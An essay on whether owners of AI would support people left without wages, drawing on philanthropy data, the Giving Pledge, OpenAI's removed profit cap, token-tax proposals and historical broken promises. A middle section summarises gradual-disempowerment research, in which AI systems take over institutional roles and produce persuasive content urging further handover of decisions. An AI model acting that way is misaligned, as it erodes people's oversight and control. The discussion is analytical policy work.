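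Even a loss that is small relative to someone's wealth can seem worth avoiding. Washington State introduced a capital gains tax in 2022, and Jeff Bezos announced the next year that he was moving to Florida. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calculated that even a $1 billion bill would have been only 0.4% of his wealth. Bezos said he wanted to be near his parents and his rocket company, so the tax may not have been the reason. In 2026 he gave away $629 million of Amazon stock, less than 0.3% of his stake (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). People often resent paying a tax much more than giving away the same amount.

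Giving well also takes effort. Musk has called philanthropy "very hard" (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ Americans gave a record*). If he means that it is hard to find good uses for so much money, AI could reduce this obstacle by doing much of the work.

Status complicates things further, because nobody can produce more of it for everyone. Alexander accepts that it might bother people if a neighbour's moon will always be 20% bigger than theirs. He answers that there are many kinds of status, and that Malala Yousafzai's has nothing to do with money. That may comfort people who already have enough, but rivalry among the owners could matter more. If two owners have 100 each and only one gives away 5, he falls behind, whereas they stay equal if both give 5. Owners who care about rank might therefore accept a tax on all of them while refusing to give alone.

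Rivalry for status could also make owners generous. One of Alexander's commenters asked what could bring a person more status than giving everyone a moon, even if each moon had to have his statue on it. But some of the cotton planters valued standing above their workers, and an owner who felt that way about everyone else would want to keep them poor.

### The years before the growth

If AI replaced workers before output had grown much, people would need a large share of it. If the economy had only doubled, replacing all wages would take 30% of output, more than Americans now redistribute through charity and government together. At 30% growth a year, faster than any large country has ever grown, output would take nearly ten years to grow thirteenfold, the point at which the second ruler's gifts are enough.

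Alexander concedes that people in the first industries affected might have a very bad time and that there might be a great many of them, and he says it is worth having savings. He calculates that $25,000 in the stock market now would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. But a large fraction of Americans own no stock, and most people in the world have never had $25,000. Many of those who have it would have to spend it during the bad years.

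The calculation also assumes that ownership of shares will still be respected. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that citizens can vote themselves an income if today's political order survives, and that nobody has much reason to respect their savings if it doesn't. The owners might lose their fortunes too, if a government or a rival with better machines seized them before they could give anything away.

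Alexander argued in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that the order might well survive. Power could be spread among so many companies and governments that no group could overthrow the rest. Democracy would then continue, and he thinks voters would probably tax the rich heavily enough to produce equality. If so, people would be safe because they still had votes, so the owners' generosity would hardly matter and the argument from weak concern would be unnecessary.

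### One donor, one enemy

Several of Alexander's readers thought the average owner's generosity didn't matter, because one generous owner could provide for everyone. A few donors already account for much of what the rich give. Scott gave $7 billion in 2025, about a third of the total value of the largest American gifts, according to *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026).

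Whether one donor would be enough depends on how much the economy grows. The world's fewer than 4,000 billionaires hold a total of $15.1 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*), or nearly $4 billion each. Suppose their fortunes grow as fast as the economy, and one billionaire with an average fortune gives away 10% of it. Each of the 8.2 billion people now alive would get about $46,000 if the economy grew a millionfold, but less than $5 if it grew a hundredfold.

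A commenter who had spent most of a career working with charities objected that donors never give enough, with few enough conditions, to change the lives of most of the people they want to help. The commenter thought only governments could do that. This is true today, but it is unsurprising given the sums involved. If very wealthy Americans had divided everything they gave in 2025 equally among the world's people, each person would have received about $13. The objection about conditions would still apply to a donor with a million times as much money.

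Another reader pointed out that a single owner can also do great harm. If one billionaire wants to protect the white rhino and another wants its horn, the rhino is in danger. A donor can make up for any number of owners who do nothing by paying for everything himself, but if an owner attacks people or takes their land, the donor has to be strong enough to stop him. The reader feared that the donor might not be, because scruples would put him at a disadvantage.

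Suppose there are 100 owners, and each has a 5% chance of being willing to support everyone and a 1% chance of wanting to hurt them. If their characters are independent, there is a 99% chance of at least one benefactor, but also a 63% chance of at least one enemy. With a single owner, the chances are 5% and 1%. Spreading ownership therefore makes people much less likely to starve, but it protects them from violence only if the other owners, or a government, can restrain the worst one. The owners' characters may not be independent, though, because rich people often know one another and copy what their friends do.

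### Living on gifts

A large income from a donor can still be insecure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that people can now refuse to work if the pay is too low. Once nobody wants their work, their income would depend only on politics and law, and whoever was in charge could halve it for people whose opinions they disliked. Unlike the cotton planters, an owner of AI would not need obedient workers, but he might still enjoy obedience or want to silence critics.

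The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and people who live comfortably only because an owner allows it have lost something that money can't make up for. Alexander would probably agree with part of this, since he calls rule by a tiny number of people a serious concern, distinct from poverty.

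A lump sum would leave people less dependent on the giver than regular payments would. Someone who receives $2,000 a week has to worry about whether the next payment will come, while someone who has received $2 million and invested it can say what she likes, provided the courts still protect her property. In a very fast-growing economy, people might build up such a sum themselves. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year, so anyone who saved half of the first payment would soon have $25 million. An owner who wanted people to be well off could let them buy shares, but one who also wanted them to stay grateful might prefer weekly payments.

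## Competition, inheritance and promises

Concern for ordinary people could lose influence even if no owner came to care less. The wealth of owners who give money away grows more slowly than that of owners who reinvest it, so over time generous owners may control a shrinking share of the economy.

Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn 10% a year. At the end of each year one of them gives away 2% of her wealth, while the other keeps everything.

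| | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver's wealth | 100 | 4,275 | 183,000 |
| Saver's wealth | 100 | 11,739 | 1,378,000 |
| Giver's share of the total | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Giver's next yearly gift | 2.2 | 94 | 4,021 |

After 50 years the giver's share of the two fortunes has fallen from 50% to about 27%, but her yearly gift has grown about 43-fold. The size of the gift matters most if people need things that machines can make more of, such as food and medicine, while her share matters most when owners compete for something fixed, such as land. The two fortunes together grew 80-fold, so if land prices rose as fast, her gift would buy only about half as much land as at the start. Her share also matters if owners fight and military strength depends on wealth, because the saver starts out as strong as she is and ends up nearly three times as strong, and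 the gifts stop if he then seizes her property.

If both owners earned a higher return of 30% a year, the giver would still have 27% of the total after 50 years, but her yearly gift would have grown about 180,000-fold.

The saver in this example is unusually frugal. An owner who spends 2% of his wealth on yachts falls behind just as fast as one who gives 2% to the poor. A generous owner could keep up with the saver for decades by reinvesting everything, then give it away. So competition favours owners who delay spending, whether on themselves or on others. But waiting doesn't help people who need help now, and it helps people later only if she, or whoever inherits from her, still wants to give.

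### Institutions that run without people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. A government needs clerks and soldiers who will carry out its orders, and a film studio needs audiences and actors. Once machines can fill these roles better, institutions that keep people involved fall behind those that don't.

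Competition could end powerful actors' dependence on ordinary people without anyone planning it. A bank whose staff approve every loan may lose customers to a bank whose AI approves loans in seconds. An army that waits for an officer's decision may lose to one that doesn't. The slower bank or army can keep up by giving machines a little more of the work, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

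Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. People without wages, for example, have less money to spend on politics. AI systems could also produce most of what people read and watch, including arguments for handing over more decisions. Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think even that group could lose control, since an owner who keeps overruling profitable machines would fall behind, just as the giver would.

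### Would the owners lose too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that states would lose a reason to look after citizens, and that power could end up with a few owners and officials. He doubts that those few would lose power too. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. These owners could have AI invest for them, and as long as they had most of the money, they would decide what kinds of culture were worth producing.

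Davidson also points out that only a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies might need to cooperate. If they saw that competition was about to take away their power, they would have strong reason to agree on limits, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

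A defender of the original argument could reply that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. But kings fought to keep their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, which suggests that owners would notice a threat to their position and resist it. The dispute matters less for ordinary people, because either way they have lost their leverage over whoever, or whatever, is in charge.

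A different objection is that ordinary people would resist much earlier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, where every reaction makes matters worse. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise while strikes and votes still work. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before the technology that people fear.

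He is probably right that people will resist, but it is harder to say whether resistance would help them. A frightened public might win lasting rights, but the owners might also take fright and hurry to automate the police.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected in June 2026 that law, rights and democracy depend on more than who owns what. Plenty of evidence supports this. Disabled people won expensive legal rights without owning much, and Norwegian voters kept control of oil wealth that their work did little to produce. So we can't assume that whoever owns the machines will also own the state. But a court's judgment has an effect only if someone carries it out. Until now police, clerks and soldiers have done so, and some of them have refused to obey a leader who defied the courts. If machines enforced the law, it would restrain their owners only if the machines obeyed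 the courts rather than the owners.

### Heirs and successors

Owners and rulers also die, and their successors may want different things. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Generosity* (Wilhelm and colleagues, 2008) compared charitable giving by American parents and their adult children. Gifts to religious organisations were as strongly correlated across generations as income and wealth were. The correlation was weaker for other gifts, including those to relieve poverty.

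If children's generosity is only weakly correlated with their parents', a founder's unusual generosity or meanness fades over time, and later generations behave more and more like other owners. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the average owner gives away 5% of a fortune, one founder gives away 50%, and each generation keeps a third of the difference between its parents and the average. The founder's children give 20%, her grandchildren 10% and her great-grandchildren about 7%. The descendants of an owner who gave nothing also move towards 5%.

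Norms among owners could change. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović 2026, written with Nils Gilman) describes Americans who are in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital. They make up about 30% of the top tenth by total income, and their share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. Many of today's rich therefore still have jobs. If AI ended highly paid work, their children could inherit the capital without ever having had a boss or a colleague. Those children would have fewer chances to learn concern for other people by depending on them.

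Some heirs seem more generous than their parents. The Giving Pledge is a campaign that asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Katherine Lorenz, who leads a network of heirs for the campaign, sees young people pressing their parents to give more and give it faster (Fore, 2026, *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge*). Fore also cites a survey in which nearly a third of American adults under 30 thought it morally wrong to be extremely rich, compared with a tenth of those aged 65 and over. But heirs who join a philanthropy network are unlikely to be typical, and people who disapprove of great wealth may think differently once they inherit it.

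Founders can put a foundation's purpose in writing, but trustees have to interpret it. Henry Ford's grandson resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it depended on capitalism but barely seemed to recognize this. By then the foundation was doing far more about poverty and civil rights than his grandfather had ever seemed to want. So a change in purpose can benefit people the founder didn't have in mind.

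A precise purpose can last longer. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California. Their value soon rose above $250 million, and the foundation managing the money asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. Marin's officials opposed the request, and in 1986 the court kept the money in Marin, one of the richest counties in the United States.

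Who succeeds a ruler matters most where nobody can restrain the successor. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of each change was largely due to chance. Economic growth rose or fell after autocrats died, but they found no clear effect in democracies. Growth doesn't measure a ruler's concern for people, but the result suggests that each succession could make life much better or much worse for an autocrat's subjects.

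This gamble has gone well for Oman so far. Sultan Qaboos died in 2020 after almost fifty years in power, and his cousin Haitham succeeded him. Haitham introduced a sales tax, but from 2024 his government also paid a monthly allowance for every child and every citizen aged 60 or over. Protests about jobs in 2021 may have encouraged him to provide these allowances.

### Promises to people who lose their leverage

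People who expect to lose their bargaining power can ask for promises before it goes, but such promises have sometimes been broken afterwards. In 1868, after Lakota fighters had forced the US army to abandon its forts on a trail through their hunting grounds, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Within three years the army had defeated most of those who resisted, and Congress had taken the hills after threatening to cut off the food rations that many Sioux had come to depend on. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $105 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

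After India became independent in 1947, its princes gave up their territories, and the government promised many of them tax-free annual payments, which the constitution guaranteed. When the government tried to end the princes' privileges in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then won a large majority, and in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, even though they were a tiny part of the budget. Many Indians thought it unfair to support former royalty, and by then the princes had no armies or territory to bargain with.

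Governments do sometimes keep promises to people who can't make trouble for them. Until 2020 the US government paid $73.13 a month to Irene Triplett, an elderly woman in a nursing home, because her father had fought in the Civil War. But she received the money under general rules that covered millions of other veterans and their families, and officials would have had to make a special effort to stop paying her. The princes and the Sioux had separate agreements, which a government could break without alarming anyone else it owed money.

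### The Giving Pledge

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth, either during their lives or when they die. The promise is moral and has no legal force.

*The Giving Pledge at 15*, a 2025 report from IPS, a think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth, examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in its first year. Among those still alive, only John and Laura Arnold had given away half their wealth. The 32 who were still billionaires had become 166% richer on average after inflation. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half their wealth, though executors were still settling some of the estates.

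The living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it when they die. A spokesperson for the pledge told a reporter that the report was "misleading" because it excluded gifts to foundations, according to Lake. But the count of who has kept the promise seems to include those gifts, since it includes the Arnolds, who gave mostly to their own foundation. IPS does object to how much money stays in foundations, which received about 80% of what the first signers gave.

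Fast-growing fortunes cause much of the difficulty. The giver in the earlier example gives away 2% of her wealth every year for 50 years. The think tank divides her total gifts by the sum of those gifts and her remaining wealth, and by that measure she would have given away only 22%. She would still have to leave a great deal to charity in her will, and she wouldn't be alive to check that the money was given.

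Social pressure to sign has also weakened. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that only four people or families signed in 2024 and fourteen in 2025. Thiel, an investor, says he has encouraged signers to withdraw and that most of those he has talked to regret signing. Taryn Jensen, the pledge's interim leader, responds that it created norms where few existed and that many signers have already done what they promised. Both could be right, since a norm can influence people for ten years and then lose that influence.

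Buffett's own giving shows how a donor can keep a general promise and abandon a particular one. In 2006 he made what he called an "irrevocable" pledge to support the Gates Foundation every year, on the condition, among others, that Bill or Melinda Gates was alive and active in it. He gave it $48 billion over the years but nothing in 2026, when he said that his remaining shares, worth about $140 billion, would all go to four foundations linked to his family by the end of 2034 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). The break followed revelations about Gates's alleged links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Buffett had understandable reasons and is still giving his fortune away, but the people the Gates Foundation helps had nothing to do with Epstein and have no claim on the money.

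A deadline makes it easier to see whether a donor is on track. In 2020, Jeff Bezos promised to spend $10 billion on the climate and nature by 2030. John reports that his fund has spent about a quarter of the money, with four years to go.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a business to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the investors' caps would go to the non-profit, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

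In May 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ordinary shares would replace the capped ones. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but that there were now many strong competitors. The change took effect that October. It left the non-profit with about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

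OpenAI removed the cap before it had cost investors anything, and whether the public lost by this depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the cap had limited investors' total returns to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap, while its 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, while its stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares bring. So the change leaves the non-profit with more money if OpenAI's value is modest, but less in the extreme futures where AI has replaced most work and people need the money most.

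Although the people the cap was meant to benefit had no vote or shares, outsiders did save part of the original arrangement. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's purposes.

### A tax before the motive goes

Governments could also commit themselves early. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position* that governments tax AI use while they still want to help workers. Companies charge for language models by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Under a 10% token tax, a customer would pay the government an extra ten cents for each dollar of tokens bought. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also get some of the money. The cloud companies that run the models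 would check how many tokens the AI companies had sold.

Irwin and colleagues cite oil states as a warning of what happens once that motive is gone. They wrongly say that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, but Equatorial Guinea would have supported their argument.

The tax is designed for a period when people still do most of the buying. It falls only on final customers and exempts sales between businesses to avoid taxing the same product several times. If AI firms came to trade mostly with one another, as Drago and Laine expect, or if owners used their machines for their own projects, there would be few taxable sales. Irwin and colleagues leave that economy aside because they think only the most extreme forecasts predict it.

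A second weakness is that the tax guarantees income to the government, but later politicians would decide how much of it reaches the people. A government that no longer needed its citizens could keep collecting the tax and spend it all on drones. An early law would help more if it also specified who must receive the money.

Alaska has tried both kinds of promise. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund and has barred politicians from spending the principal. An ordinary law set the yearly dividend that the fund pays to each resident. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year. The constitutional promise has held, but legislators now argue about the dividend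 every year, even though its recipients can vote.

### What makes a promise hard to undo

A promise is more likely to last if several independent people or bodies must agree before anyone can break it. Suppose a single owner has a 20% chance of wanting to break the promise in any decade. The promise then has about a 33% chance of lasting 50 years. If three independent bodies must all agree, and each has a 20% chance of being willing in any decade, that chance rises to about 96%. But if one person appoints all three, it may fall back to about 33%.

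People who are promised something may need some power of their own to ensure the promise is kept. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying the bankers who had lent him money. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and people with money to lend had allies there. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports that government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The government wanted the money for a war with France, and lenders were willing to provide it because they now expected to be repaid.

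When beneficiaries are too weak to enforce a promise, someone else may gain by enforcing it. Marin County's officials defended the Buck money because it was spent in their county. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024 over what he said were its founding promises. Such rivals have money and lawyers that the public lacks. But they want to weaken a competitor, and they may accept a settlement that does so without helping anyone else.

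Giving people property avoids some of these problems because they don't have to rely on someone to keep paying them, but they can still lose it. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply. Within a few years a small group owned much of the country's most valuable industry. Alaskans can't sell their part of the permanent fund, which is one reason they all still have it.

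Rules that nobody can change also preserve mistakes, as the poorer counties around Marin found out. Promising people a share of output would adapt better than promising a fixed sum, because nobody knows how large an AI economy will be or what people will need to buy in it. The owners would also be more likely to agree to a share if they were asked early. OpenAI's investors accepted a cap on their returns in 2019, when presumably few of them expected to reach it.
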